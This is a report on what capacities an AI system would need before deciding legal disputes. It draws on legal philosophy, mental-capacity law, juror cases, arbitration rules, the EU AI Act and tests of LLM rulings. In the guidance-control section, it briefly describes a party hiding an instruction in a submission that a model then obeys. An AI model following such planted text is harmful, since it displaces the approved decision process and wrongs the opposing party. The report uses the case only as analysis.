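# Which functional capacities should be required before AI holds adjudicative roles

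## What does an adjudicator do, and why ask about capacities?

An adjudicator is a third party who settles a dispute with a decision that binds the people in it. Judges and jurors do this in courts, arbitrators under private agreements, and tribunal members in fields such as tax, housing and immigration. Adjudicators have always been human. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained to predict text, can now take a case file and produce a document with all the parts of a judgment: findings of fact, a statement of the law, an order and reasons. Courts in several countries use AI for tasks that support the decision, and some legal scholars argue that a good enough system could make the decision itself.

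Whether to let an AI system adjudicate depends in part on what it can do. A functional capacity is an ability defined by what its holder can reliably do, regardless of what the holder is made of or whether it is conscious. The philosophy of responsibility and legal doctrine suggest four capacities an adjudicator may need: responsiveness to reasons, stable commitments, answerability and susceptibility to sanction. Each corresponds to a duty of the office, so this report describes the office first.

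### The parts of adjudication

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the classic account in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), which defines adjudication by how the affected parties take part in it. Disputants present proofs and reasoned arguments to someone whose job is to attend to them, whereas citizens take part in an election by voting.

Fuller argued that an account of adjudication should start from the parties' guaranteed hearing, because the need for an impartial judge follows from it. He rejected the reverse approach, which starts from the judge's impartiality and infers a duty to hear both sides. Judges at livestock fairs and baseball umpires must also be impartial, but they do not adjudicate. A livestock judge may refuse to let owners argue for their cattle, because hearing argument is not part of the job. The guarantee also separates adjudication from an election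 campaign, where candidates may offer excellent arguments but voters have no duty to listen. A voter who dozes off during a campaign speech therefore breaches no duty, while a judge who sleeps through counsel's argument does.

From this Fuller drew what he called a "burden of rationality". A farmer who trades surplus potatoes for onions need only say that the trade suited both sides, but a judge is expected to defend a ruling on general grounds. If the parties can influence the outcome only through proof and argument, a decision that makes no pretence to rationality turns their participation into a farce. The same burden applies to the parties' claims. Someone who says "give me that" may be begging or threatening, whereas someone who claims a right to the thing appeals to a principle by which others can test the claim.

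In adjudication, parties present proofs and arguments to a third party, who finds the facts, applies norms to them and gives a binding decision with reasons. This working definition includes the powers that courts and arbitrators hold. Jurors fit this definition except that they usually don't give reasons for their verdict.

Fuller also thought that some problems do not suit adjudication. In one example, a collector left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without saying which museum should get which picture. If one museum received the Renoir, it might want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so the value of each painting to a museum depended on which others it received. Fuller called such problems polycentric and compared them to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand shifts the tension in all the others. Setting wages and prices through lawsuits would raise the same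 problem on a larger scale. Courts would be too slow, he wrote, but the more basic problem was that each possible award would affect a different set of people, and no hearing could give them all a meaningful say. A fast machine would solve only the problem of speed. Fuller added that nearly every lawsuit has some polycentric element, so whether a case suits adjudication is a matter of degree.

### Predicting, assisting and deciding

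Software can forecast a ruling, help a judge reach one, or make one. In *Artificial intelligence*, Bennett Moses (2024) distinguishes exercising judgment from predicting the likely outcome of a case and from simulation, which produces text that resembles a judgment. She argues that people would not replace voting with polling, even if same-day polls almost never differed from the count, because what matters is the choice the electorate makes at that moment. Similarly, she thinks neither prediction nor artificial reasons can replace judgment, even where no observer could tell the difference. She is responding to the legal scholar Benjamin Alarie, whose work supports replacing judges once a system's output is as good as theirs.

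The analogy supports only part of her argument. A poll lacks authority because it reports a choice that voters still have to make. But if a legislature gave an AI system the power to decide small claims, the system's output would be the decision, with no later human ruling to predict. Her remaining claim, that generating reasons is not exercising judgment, needs an account of what judgment involves.

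Forecasting a ruling and making one differ partly in which facts each may properly use. A forecaster can use any fact that improves the forecast, including the judge's name and the reputation of the claimant's law firm, but a judge may not treat either fact as a reason for a ruling. A system that predicts rulings very accurately may therefore be relying on facts in a way that would disqualify a judge, and its accuracy alone does not show whether it is.

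The difference between assisting a judge and deciding a case is one of degree. Bennett Moses borrows a distinction from Tania Sourdin, another Australian legal scholar, between "Judge AI", which replaces the judge, and "supportive Judge AI", which helps one, but treats the two as ends of a scale. Bennett Moses writes that a human judge who barely understands a tool and trusts its output is very close to Judge AI. Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), describes uses ranging from summaries of evidence to sentencing recommendations and draft judgments. He asks whether a court's duty to give reasons limits how far such use can go before the legal character of the act changes. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence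 and Judging* (2026) reports that Todd Smith, John Howard and Ralph Edezhath propose a way to identify the parts of adjudicative work where a high-performing model would not offend due process, the requirement of fair procedure.

Judges' use of AI has already led to litigation. One court held that judicial immunity, which shields judges from suits over their official acts, covered a judge who had allegedly relied wholly on AI in an order, according to the headline of Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026).

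### Where AI takes part today

Kardeş, Göksu and Yaylalı, who work for a company that develops legal AI, surveyed court practice in *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) and found that no country has replaced its judges with AI. The most extensive system they describe is China's. Software in the country's "smart courts" reviews case files, finds relevant statutes and precedents, drafts decisions in simple cases and flags procedural errors in judges' rulings. The internet courts in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou work entirely online. *Robot judge*, an article from the Estonian law firm Ellex, makes the stronger claim that AI generates judgments in the internet courts under human oversight. How near this comes to AI deciding cases depends on how closely the supervising judge studies the file and how often the judge changes the draft.

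Elsewhere, the typical tool gives advice. Kardeş and colleagues cite American programs such as COMPAS, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, for use in bail and sentencing. They also cite a pilot in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak that recommends a sentencing range based on similar past cases. Private arbitration has gone further. The American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator that drafts awards for a human arbitrator to review.

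Estonia is often mistakenly cited as an example of AI adjudication. In March 2019, the magazine Wired reported that the country's justice ministry had asked its chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" for small claims. Other outlets repeated the story, including the World Economic Forum in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019), which added that a human judge would be able to revise the decisions. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the ministry called the Wired article misleading and said that the public sector had never had such a project or even the ambition to pursue one. The ministry did plan to automate the order for payment procedure, a simple process that handles about half of the country's civil cases. Its two machine-learning projects at the time transcribed hearings and removed names from published decisions.

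### How a language model produces a decision

Suppose a tribunal gave an LLM a dispute over a rental deposit. An official or a program would first put together instructions for the task and the form of the answer, the parties' statements and evidence, and perhaps the relevant statute. Software would split this text into tokens (words or fragments of words). The model would then calculate a score for every token that could come next, turn the scores into probabilities, draw one token, add it to the text and repeat. The decision is the text that builds up this way. Many current models generate a long stretch of working before the answer, and some can search a legal database, but they produce the working and the search requests by the same process.

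A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters each draw. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens. Take a point in the text where only two words are possible, "allowed" with a score of 2 and "dismissed" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 the model writes "allowed" about 73 per cent of the time. At 0.5 the figure rises to about 88 per cent, and at 2 it falls to about 62. As the temperature approaches zero the model takes the higher-scoring word every time, although small numerical differences in how servers carry out the calculation can still tip a close choice. At ordinary settings, then, the same file can produce different decisions on different runs. A low temperature reduces the variation without making the favoured answer any more correct.

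The input also has a maximum length, called the context window. Kardeş and colleagues cite 2023 research in which models used material at the beginning and end of a long input better than material in the middle, and a 2025 study in which the usable length was well short of the advertised one. Newer models handle longer files, but a tribunal would still need to know whether a document on page 400 can affect the result.

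Deciding a case does not change a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it calculates scores. If the model interprets a clause on Monday and the same clause comes up on Tuesday, the second decision will take no account of the first unless a person or software includes Monday's ruling in Tuesday's input. Developers also replace models with new versions, which may treat an identical case file differently. The candidate for the office is therefore a particular version with its instructions, settings and whatever record of past decisions it receives, rather than the model in general.

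### The duties of an office and the abilities of its holder

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated several meanings of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Some people thought him insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions, and the courts later held him legally responsible for the deaths. Karin Boxer examines the story in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*.

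The captain's responsibility for safety is what Hart called role-responsibility. The duties attached to a distinctive place in a social organisation are the responsibilities of whoever holds it. The doctors, by contrast, were talking about capacity-responsibility. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) explains this as the possession of psychological capacities, such as understanding, reasoning and self-control, that a natural person needs to be morally responsible and, in most cases, legally liable.

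The philosopher Nicole Vincent connects responsibilities to capacities. Her *Responsibility* (2009) describes Jane, a conscientious eight-year-old who makes her own lunch and looks out for her brother John, who is seventeen, skips school and cannot be trusted with anything. John has the abilities of a responsible person, which Jane does not have yet, so he has more responsibilities and can be blamed for more. Porter and colleagues reach a similar rule from engineering, that a role-responsibility should be practically achievable given the holder's capabilities and the support available. They say that expecting a human driver to take over a self-driving car instantly would break this rule.

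Jane's example also shows that a good record does not prove capacity. She has behaved well every day so far, and Vincent calls her a responsible little girl because of it, but nobody would infer that she can manage the household in an emergency. Similarly, an AI system might have made a thousand sound rulings and still lack the capacities an adjudicator needs. The way to find out is to test it on cases unlike those thousand.

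One objection to inferring required abilities from duties comes from the legal scholar Peter Cane, who argues in *Role Responsibility* (2016) that responsibility in public institutions rests on authority and power, not on physical or mental capacity. The argument has some force, since a minister answers for a department's errors whether or not the minister could have prevented them. But it concerns who bears the duties of an office once someone holds it. An appointing body has to choose among candidates, and it would be strange to choose one who cannot do the work on the ground that the duties will attach anyway.

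Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems can have tasks but no duties, legal or moral, because the law does not recognise them as persons and because they cannot choose to act differently. If so, the duty to decide fairly would remain with the people and institutions that deploy the system. They would still need to ask about the system's capacities to know whether it can carry out the task in a way that discharges their duty.

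### From duties to capacities

An adjudicator must decide based on the law and the evidence. This requires reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise the reasons that bear on a decision and to decide differently when those reasons differ. Fuller's definition makes this ability nearly indispensable, because if no proof or argument could have changed the outcome, the parties had a hearing in form only, even if the outcome was right.

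The duty to treat like cases alike over time requires stable commitments, meaning norms that the decision-maker has adopted, keeps to under pressure and revises only openly and for reasons. The definition allows for revision because rigid consistency would also be a defect. Fuller observed that courts can deal with unforeseen problems only if they may reformulate their precedents as new cases reveal those problems. Bennett Moses gives a harder case, an eighteenth-century judge preserved in a machine. She writes that one could teach him modern doctrine, but asks whether he could see women and non-white people as his equals in dignity. An LLM also poses the opposite difficulty, because it has no past rulings to keep to unless someone supplies a record of them.

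Most adjudicative offices carry a duty to give reasons. This duty leads to answerability, which means that others can properly demand an adjudicator's reasons, and that the adjudicator can give them and reconsider when challenged. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, treats the ability to explain oneself as the most basic kind of responsibility. The explanation can be a bad justification or a feeble excuse, as long as it offers reasons that guided the agent. A person who cites a neurological disorder has explained what happened but has not given a reason for doing it. By the same standard, describing the weights and training data behind an LLM's ruling would explain how the text was produced but would not give the losing party a reason for the decision.

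Accountability is the hardest duty to turn into a capacity. In *Responsibility*, Tognazzini (2013) describes the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between attributability, which concerns whether conduct expresses what an agent stands for, and accountability, which concerns whether the agent deserves blame, sanctions or punishment. In this second sense, an accountable adjudicator must be susceptible to sanction, meaning that a penalty can have its intended effect on it. But people also call officials accountable when a higher body can overturn their decisions or remove them, and both remedies work even if the official doesn't mind them. It is therefore less clear that the office requires susceptibility to sanction than that it requires the other three capacities.

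Bennett Moses's list of what a judge needs overlaps with these four. She says a judge must be able to exercise judgment, be attuned to the morality of the community, and be subject in a meaningful sense to the same law as everyone else. Attunement can count as part of reasons-responsiveness wherever the law itself uses moral standards, such as "reasonable" care or "unconscionable" terms. Her third requirement goes beyond function because it rests partly on what prison or losing money would be like for the judge.

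### Why personhood is a different question

Debates about AI in public office often turn to whether an AI system could be a person. But legal personhood, the status of being able to bear rights and duties, does not show fitness to judge. Porter and colleagues note that institutions have this status and AI systems do not. Yet many laws bar companies, which are legal persons, from sitting as arbitrators. Newborn children are also legal persons, but they cannot judge a case.

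Kardeş and colleagues distinguish an AI system's legal status from its role in practice, and argue that a system that analyses a file or extracts the structure of the evidence is already a "de facto actor" even though it has no rights. A legislature might let such a system issue small-claims decisions and make the court liable for its errors, without declaring the system a person. It could also grant AI systems personhood so that they can own property or pay compensation, and still bar them from deciding cases.

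### Formalism and realism

People who agree on all four capacities may still disagree about what makes a decision good. Formalists hold that judges do or should apply the rules as given. Realists hold that policy, sympathy and circumstance also influence judges, and some think this is often right.

A tenant files a claim one day after a statutory deadline because she was in hospital, and the statute allows no extensions. A formalist would say that the claim fails and that the judge may not weigh the hospital stay. A realist would expect many judges to look for a way around the deadline, perhaps by reading "file" generously, and might think better of them for it. This disagreement affects how researchers evaluate an AI system. Those who score rulings by the text of the statute will count a win for the tenant as an error, while those who score them by what sitting judges do may count it as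 correct.

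## What capacities does the law already demand of people who decide cases?

The law's most detailed tests of decision-making ability apply to people deciding about their own lives, such as patients who refuse surgery. These tests divide decision-making into parts that an examiner can check separately. Judges, jurors and arbitrators face much less scrutiny, because the law mostly assumes that an adult human can do the work.

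### Tests for decisions about one's own life

In England and Wales, section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists four things a person must be able to do to make a decision: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate the decision. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or not deciding. The standard is lenient. Someone who can follow an explanation in simple language or with visual aids counts as understanding the information, and someone who retains it only briefly may still be able to decide. The Act also presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise decision alone does not rebut that presumption.

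American standards for competence to consent to treatment vary by state, but most draw on a similar list of abilities, which the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso described in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988): expressing a choice, understanding the information, appreciating one's own situation and reasoning about the options. Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*, applies the list to a 75-year-old diabetic woman with a gangrenous foot. She refuses amputation, saying she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact, but her doctor has noticed growing confusion and signs of depression. The doctor should ask her to state her decision, explain her illness and the treatment in her own words, say what she believes will happen without surgery, and describe how she reached her choice.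 If she can do all this, she is competent, even though her choice may well kill her. Appelbaum adds that she should have to perform relatively well because her life is at stake, but some commentators reject raising the standard with the stakes.

Both tests apply to a particular decision. Cardiff University's *Mental capacity* explains that the English test concerns the information relevant to a specific decision. *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind, notes that a person may lack capacity for a complicated decision, such as whether to move into a care home, but still have it for simpler ones. A diagnosis of dementia or psychosis does not prove incapacity, although according to Appelbaum doctors sometimes wrongly treat it as proof.

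An AI system would likewise need a separate finding of capacity for each kind of case. A system that can decide parking appeals might be unable to decide where a child should live. Being a language model would not show that a system lacks either ability, just as a diagnosis does not show that a patient lacks capacity.

### What each ability would mean for a language model

Communicating a decision is the easiest of these abilities for an LLM. But Appelbaum notes that frequent reversals of choice caused by a psychiatric or neurological condition may indicate incapacity. A model that allows an appeal on one run and dismisses it on the next has a comparable defect, although it is caused by random sampling.

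Retention is also fairly easy for a model within a single case, since the file is in its input. Under the English test, a patient need only remember the information long enough to decide, but an adjudicator may need to connect testimony from the first week of a trial with a document from the fifth.

Understanding is harder to test in a model than in a patient. Doctors ask patients to paraphrase because a confused person usually can't. Developers train LLMs to produce this kind of text, so a good paraphrase from an LLM is weaker evidence of understanding. An examiner would learn more by changing a clause in a lease and checking whether the model's account of who owes what changes accordingly.

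A person can understand information without being able to use or weigh it. A patient with a severe needle phobia may understand that an injection would save her life and still be unable to act on that knowledge. Similarly, a model might summarise a witness statement correctly and then give the same ruling it would have given without it. The doctor's question, "How did you decide?", helps only if the answer describes what produced the decision.

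Here the medical test is also too lenient for an adjudicator. Appelbaum writes that it assesses how patients reason, not what they choose, because patients have the right to make "unreasonable" choices. Judges have no such right, so an examiner would have to check whether the reasons support the ruling under the governing law.

Appreciation is the hardest capacity to apply to adjudicators, because it concerns the decision-maker's own situation. A patient may know that untreated gangrene often kills people and yet deny that she has it. Courts have held that patients who do not acknowledge their illness cannot make valid decisions about treating it. Neither a judge nor an LLM deciding an eviction case stands to lose a home, so an adjudicator must instead appreciate that the order will affect actual people.

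Tests can check whether a system connects the facts of a case with its own decision. Suppose the law allows a judge to postpone an eviction for hardship, and the file shows that a disabled tenant would lose her home care if she had to leave by Friday. A system that recites this fact but orders her out by Friday, without considering a later date, has failed to make that connection. Some people think a judge must also grasp what losing a home is like. That goes beyond a functional capacity, and no test of this kind could satisfy them.

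The two settings also call for different kinds of evidence. In their 1988 article, Appelbaum and Grisso wrote that patients should have the chance to show their highest level of mental functioning. Appelbaum later advised treating a fever or bringing in a trusted friend, and where possible assessing a patient twice before finding incapacity. These precautions make sense when the risk is taking away a person's right to decide. Litigants, however, depend on how the adjudicator performs on the day, so a tribunal would need to know how a system handles a badly organised file or a misleading submission, as well as how it performs at its best.

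### Jurors and judges

In English law, the Juries Act 1974 disqualifies anyone who lacks capacity, within the meaning of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, to serve as a juror. In the United States, a federal statute excludes people if a mental or physical infirmity prevents them from serving satisfactorily, or if they don't know enough English to fill in the juror qualification form. Neither country has doctors examine everyone it summons for jury service.

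In 1912, the US Supreme Court accepted in *Jordan v. Com. of Massachusetts* (reproduced on FindLaw) that due process implies a tribunal "both impartial and mentally competent to afford a hearing". Jordan, who faced execution after a jury convicted him of murder, had asked for a new trial on the ground that one juror had been insane during the first. According to the summary on Justia, a legal website, the juror became insane after the verdict, and the trial court found that he had probably been of sufficient mental capacity while he served. Jordan argued that a probability was not enough, but the Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the conviction.

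That phrase fits Fuller's account of adjudication, in which the qualities required of a judge follow from the parties' hearing. But the Court did not define mental competence, and it let a death sentence stand on a finding that the juror was more likely than not sane.

*Tanner v. United States* (1987) shows how reluctant courts are to investigate jurors' conduct. After a jury convicted two men of fraud, a juror told a defence lawyer by phone that several jurors had drunk at lunch and slept through the afternoons. A second juror, Daniel Hardy, later described the jury as "one big party". He said that seven jurors drank during lunch breaks, that he and three others regularly smoked marijuana, and that two jurors had used cocaine several times. He also said that he drank with three other jurors without any of them getting drunk, and that his own reasoning was affected on only one day.

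By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that the trial judge did not have to hear the jurors' testimony. A federal rule of evidence bars jurors from testifying to challenge their own verdict, except about outside influences, and the majority held that alcohol and drugs did not count. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who wrote the opinion, accepted that investigations would sometimes expose verdicts that should be overturned, but doubted that the jury system could survive them. She thought they would make verdicts less final, discourage frank discussion in the jury room and undermine public trust. She also thought the defendants had other protection, because lawyers question jurors before a trial, court staff and lawyers can watch them during it, and jurors can report each other before the verdict.

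Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented. He wrote that questioning before the trial could not reveal which jurors would take drugs during it, and that Hardy's group had gone out of its way to avoid being seen. The judge had also said on the record that he would not take responsibility for watching the jury.

Judges undergo more selection than jurors, since most systems require legal training or years of practice. Once a judge is appointed, however, a court or minister usually looks into the judge's mental fitness only when someone reports a problem. In England, the Lord Chancellor may, with the agreement of senior judges, declare a High Court judge's office vacant if a medical certificate shows that the judge is permanently unable to do the work and cannot resign. In the American federal courts, anyone may complain that a disability prevents a judge from doing the job. Other judges can then stop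 assigning cases to that judge, but only Congress can remove a judge from office.

The suspension of Pauline Newman, a judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, shows how contentious an inquiry into a judge's fitness can become. Colleagues and staff had raised concerns about her memory, and the court's judicial council ordered medical tests. She refused them and submitted reports from her own experts, who considered her fit. In September 2023, when she was 96, the council suspended her from hearing cases for refusing to cooperate. Many countries avoid such disputes by setting a retirement age, which is 75 for judges in the United Kingdom, instead of examining individual judges, although this removes able judges along with failing ones.

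### Can a machine be presumed competent?

Courts presume that jurors are competent and inquire only after a visible failure, and they might treat an AI adjudicator the same way. It seems inconsistent to put a machine through hundreds of tests when a jury's verdict can stand without an inquiry even though jurors may have been drinking and using cocaine. But the presumption also lets much human incapacity go unnoticed. Appelbaum cites a study of 302 acutely ill medical inpatients, which estimated that as many as 48 per cent were incompetent to consent to treatment. Staff had noticed the problem in only about a quarter of those patients. Jurors are healthier than hospital patients, but the result suggests that even trained people easily overlook incapacity when they have no reason to look for it.

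But the grounds for the presumption are mostly specific to humans. Appelbaum traces it to the democratic assumption that the vast majority of people can make their own decisions, so only those at the very bottom of the performance curve count as incompetent. Long experience with other people supports that assumption. An adult who can discuss a lease sensibly can usually also notice that two receipts have different dates. Nobody has comparable experience with a new model, and its skill at drafting is a poorer guide to its other abilities.

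Failures are also harder to see in a model. People can see when a juror is asleep, but a model that has overlooked half the evidence can still produce a fluent judgment. A defect in a model can also affect every case it decides until someone finds it, whereas a drunken jury spoils only one trial.

O'Connor's reasons for limiting inquiries into jurors also have less force for AI. Running a model again on an old file does not harass jurors or inhibit their discussions. Her concern about finality remains, but a tribunal can address much of it by testing the system before using it to decide cases.

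For these reasons, the presumption of competence should not apply to a machine at first. A machine's competence would need more proof than a person's, but the standard of ability need not be higher. A tribunal could reasonably presume competence once a particular version had a long, tested record in one kind of case. The presumption would have to end when the developer replaced the model.

### Rules that require a human arbitrator

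Some arbitration laws exclude machines regardless of what they can do. Article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person (a human being, not a company or other legal entity) with the full exercise of their rights to act as an arbitrator (Légifrance, *Article 1450*, 2011). If the parties name a company, it may only organise the arbitration. The article is one of the code's rules on domestic arbitration, and *International Arbitration 2025* (Lee, Dessault and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a limit on the parties' freedom to choose their arbitrators in domestic cases. Article 1023 of the Dutch code has a similar effect, since it allows any natural person with legal capacity to be appointed.

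Article 1450 of France's arbitration law requires arbitrators to have "full exercise of rights". Before the recent reform of that law, a working group suggested requiring "legal capacity" instead. The justice ministry rejected the idea in its *Consultation publique sur le projet de décret réformant le droit de l'arbitrage* (2025) because the existing condition also excludes people who have lost rights as a criminal penalty, and so offers some guarantee of an arbitrator's probity. The final decree takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pinsent Masons' *How France's arbitration reform will affect international arbitration users*. The ministry's *Circulaire de présentation du décret n° 2026-741 du 6 août 2026* (2026) lists no change to article 1450.

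At least part of the French rule concerns trustworthiness. Article 1450 excludes a person who has lost civil rights after a fraud conviction, even though that person may be able to interpret a contract. Evidence that an AI system reads contracts accurately would not meet that concern. The ministry's explanation matters because, without it, one might assume that legislators required a human only because machines could not do the job as well, and that the rule would lose its point once they could.

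American federal law has no provision as explicit as the French one, but Evans (2026) concludes in *The Silicon Arbiter* that under the current Federal Arbitration Act, courts cannot enforce awards made without human involvement.

### The EU AI Act and the courts

The European Union's AI Act regulates the systems that courts use and does not define who may be a judge. It classes systems as high-risk if they help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a particular set of facts, or if they are used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The requirements for high-risk systems include accuracy, robustness, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements are closer to a functional standard than article 1450 is, because they concern how a system performs.

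The Act does not expressly prohibit an AI judge. Its preamble states that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that the final decision must remain a human activity. A preamble guides the interpretation of EU law but is not itself binding. The binding provisions on human oversight also support keeping the decision human, but they do not specify how closely a judge must examine a draft before signing it.

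Some court software falls outside the high-risk class. The Act's preamble gives the example of removing names from judgments, which one of the Estonian projects did. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Act also exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, which may be the case when it has no material effect on what the court decides. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, so a court could not avoid the rules by relying on a judge's signature alone.

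These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The new date for the administration of justice is 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, including courts, must comply by 2 August 2030, as datalawgy notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

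### The objection from disability rights

Some disability-rights advocates think the law should abandon functional tests of capacity. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities took this position in its General Comment No. 1 (2014), which interprets the right to equal recognition before the law. The committee argued that states apply these tests in ways that discriminate against people with disabilities. It also argued that the tests rest on the assumption that assessors can accurately judge the inner workings of the human mind, and that states then deny a basic right to anyone who fails. It wanted states to support people in making their own decisions instead of appointing substitutes to decide for them.

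If this is right about patients, a standard for adjudicators built from the same tests may need a defense. The usual one is that controlling one's own affairs differs from having power over someone else's. The woman who refuses amputation bears the main consequences of her choice, and overriding it interferes with her body and life. A judge's mistakes fall on the parties, who usually did not choose the judge and must obey the ruling. People's strong claim to run their own lives, even badly, does not extend to judging others badly.

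The reply is sound, but it does not justify excluding disabled people from courts. Citizens have an interest in equal access to public office and jury service. In 2016 the same committee found that Australia had violated the rights of two deaf people by refusing them the sign-language interpretation and live captioning they needed to serve as jurors. A fair test would be whether a juror can follow the evidence with such support. An AI system has no comparable claim to office under present law, so refusing to appoint one does not discriminate against it. A wrong refusal instead harms litigants, who may wait longer or pay more for a human decision.

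The committee's doubt about seeing into minds is harder to set aside, because it also applies to machines. Appelbaum reports a study in which five doctors who watched recordings of capacity assessments agreed with each other little more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.14 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Giving doctors specific legal standards raised kappa to 0.46, which still leaves plenty of disagreement. Examiners who relied on a general impression of whether an AI system "understands" a case would probably do no better. They can avoid some of the difficulty by specifying in advance which changes to a case should alter the ruling, then testing the system with those changes.

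## Does the system decide on the legally relevant facts and ignore the rest?

Changing a case and checking whether the ruling changes with it is a test of reasons-responsiveness. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known account of this ability in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Their subject is people's moral responsibility for their actions, but their account also helps show what a test of an adjudicator should measure.

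### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control. People have regulative control over an action if they could have done something else, and guidance control if the action comes from their own responsiveness to reasons. Suppose a learner driver turns right in a car with dual controls, and her instructor would have forced the car to the right if she had tried to go anywhere else. The learner could not have made the car go left, but she did steer it to the right. Fischer and Ravizza think guidance control is enough for responsibility. If they are right, an AI adjudicator's inability to have decided the same file differently is not an objection to using it.

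For an agent to have guidance control, the process that leads to the action, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism, must be moderately responsive to reasons and must be the agent's own.

Responsiveness combines receptivity, which is recognising reasons, with reactivity, which is acting on them. A patient who knows she needs a life-saving injection but cannot accept it because of a needle phobia is receptive but not reactive. Moderate responsiveness demands more receptivity than reactivity. People must recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand, and some of those reasons must be moral. Someone who thinks $1,000 is too much for a concert ticket but has no objection to paying $2,000 lacks such a pattern. Reactivity requires only one possible situation in which the same mechanism would lead the person to act differently because of a good reason to do so. Fischer and Ravizza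 defend this low threshold by arguing that a mechanism that can react to one reason for acting otherwise can react to any.

The philosopher Alfred Mele objected with the example of an agoraphobic man who won't leave his house even for his daughter's wedding next door but would leave if the house caught fire. The man meets the threshold, yet it seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding.

The ownership condition excludes decisions that come from hypnosis or a device implanted in the brain, even if the device responds sensibly to reasons. On this account, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which means they come to see themselves as the source of what they do and accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for it.

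We can't easily tell whether an LLM could take responsibility in this sense, because it can produce the right words without having any such view of itself. A tribunal can ask the narrower question of whether the ruling came from the process it approved. If a party hides in its written submission an instruction to find for the claimant, and the model follows it, that instruction has replaced the approved process, much as the implant replaces the agent's own.

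### Why a judge needs more than a wrongdoer

Fischer and Ravizza can set the threshold for reactivity low because people usually deserve blame for failing to act on reasons. If a thief would have stopped at the sight of a police officer, he was able to respond to reasons, and it is fair to blame him for ignoring the ones he had. By the same logic, a judge who acts on the evidence in only one case out of 100 has the ability to do so, and is to blame for ignoring it in the other 99. But nobody should appoint her, because a judge must use that ability reliably.

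An adjudicator must also ignore legally irrelevant facts. A judge who gives longer sentences on sunny days has a serious defect, even if she also considers every reason in the file. Blame has no such requirement, since a thief who steals only on sunny days is no less to blame for the theft.

The law also requires judges to disregard some considerations that are good reasons outside court. If a man has a sick child, his neighbours have a good reason to be kind to him. The child's illness may properly affect his sentence for a crime, but it has no bearing on whether he signed a contract. An adjudicator therefore has to recognise which reasons the law allows for each question.

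The ability to decide on only the legally relevant facts is, in one respect, easier to test in a machine than in a human judge. The test requires changing the facts of a case while keeping the decision-maker the same. A human judge who sees a second version of a case will remember the first, so researchers usually give the two versions to different judges, who differ in many other ways. The same LLM can decide each version with no memory of the other.

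### Measuring relevant and irrelevant changes

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, turned this idea into a test based on Chinese criminal law. They pair each case with an altered copy. Some alterations should not affect the decision, such as changing the defendant's wealth, rewording the facts or citing a statute that does not apply. Others should change it, such as making an intentional act negligent, moving a sum of money across a statutory threshold or adding facts that amount to self-defence.

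Let *x* be the original case, *τ*(*x*) the altered copy and *f* the system, so that *f*(*x*) is its decision. The first measure is invariance, taken over legally irrelevant changes:

Inv(*f*) = E[ 1{ *f*(*τ*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) } ]

The second is change alignment, taken over legally relevant changes:

Align(*f*) = E[ 1{ *f*(*τ*(*x*)) ≠ *f*(*x*) } ]

The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. E is the average over all pairs, so each measure is a share of pairs.

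A useless system can score perfectly on either measure alone. Suppose an examiner prepares 100 pairs of each kind. A system that convicts everyone never changes its verdict, so it scores 100/100 on invariance and 0/100 on change alignment. A system that changes its verdict within every pair gets the opposite scores. A system that tosses a coin between two possible verdicts scores about 50/100 on both.

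The two formulas together don't measure whether a changed decision is correct, because change alignment counts any change. If the examiner adds violence to a theft, so that the right answer becomes robbery, a system that switches from theft to fraud gets full credit. Suppose a third system changes its decision in 90 of the 100 relevant pairs but reaches the right new answer in only 55. Its change alignment is 0.90, although it got 45 of the altered cases wrong.

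Chen and colleagues do say that the new decision should match the new correct answer, which they call *y*_τ, but their formula leaves this out. A stricter measure would include it:

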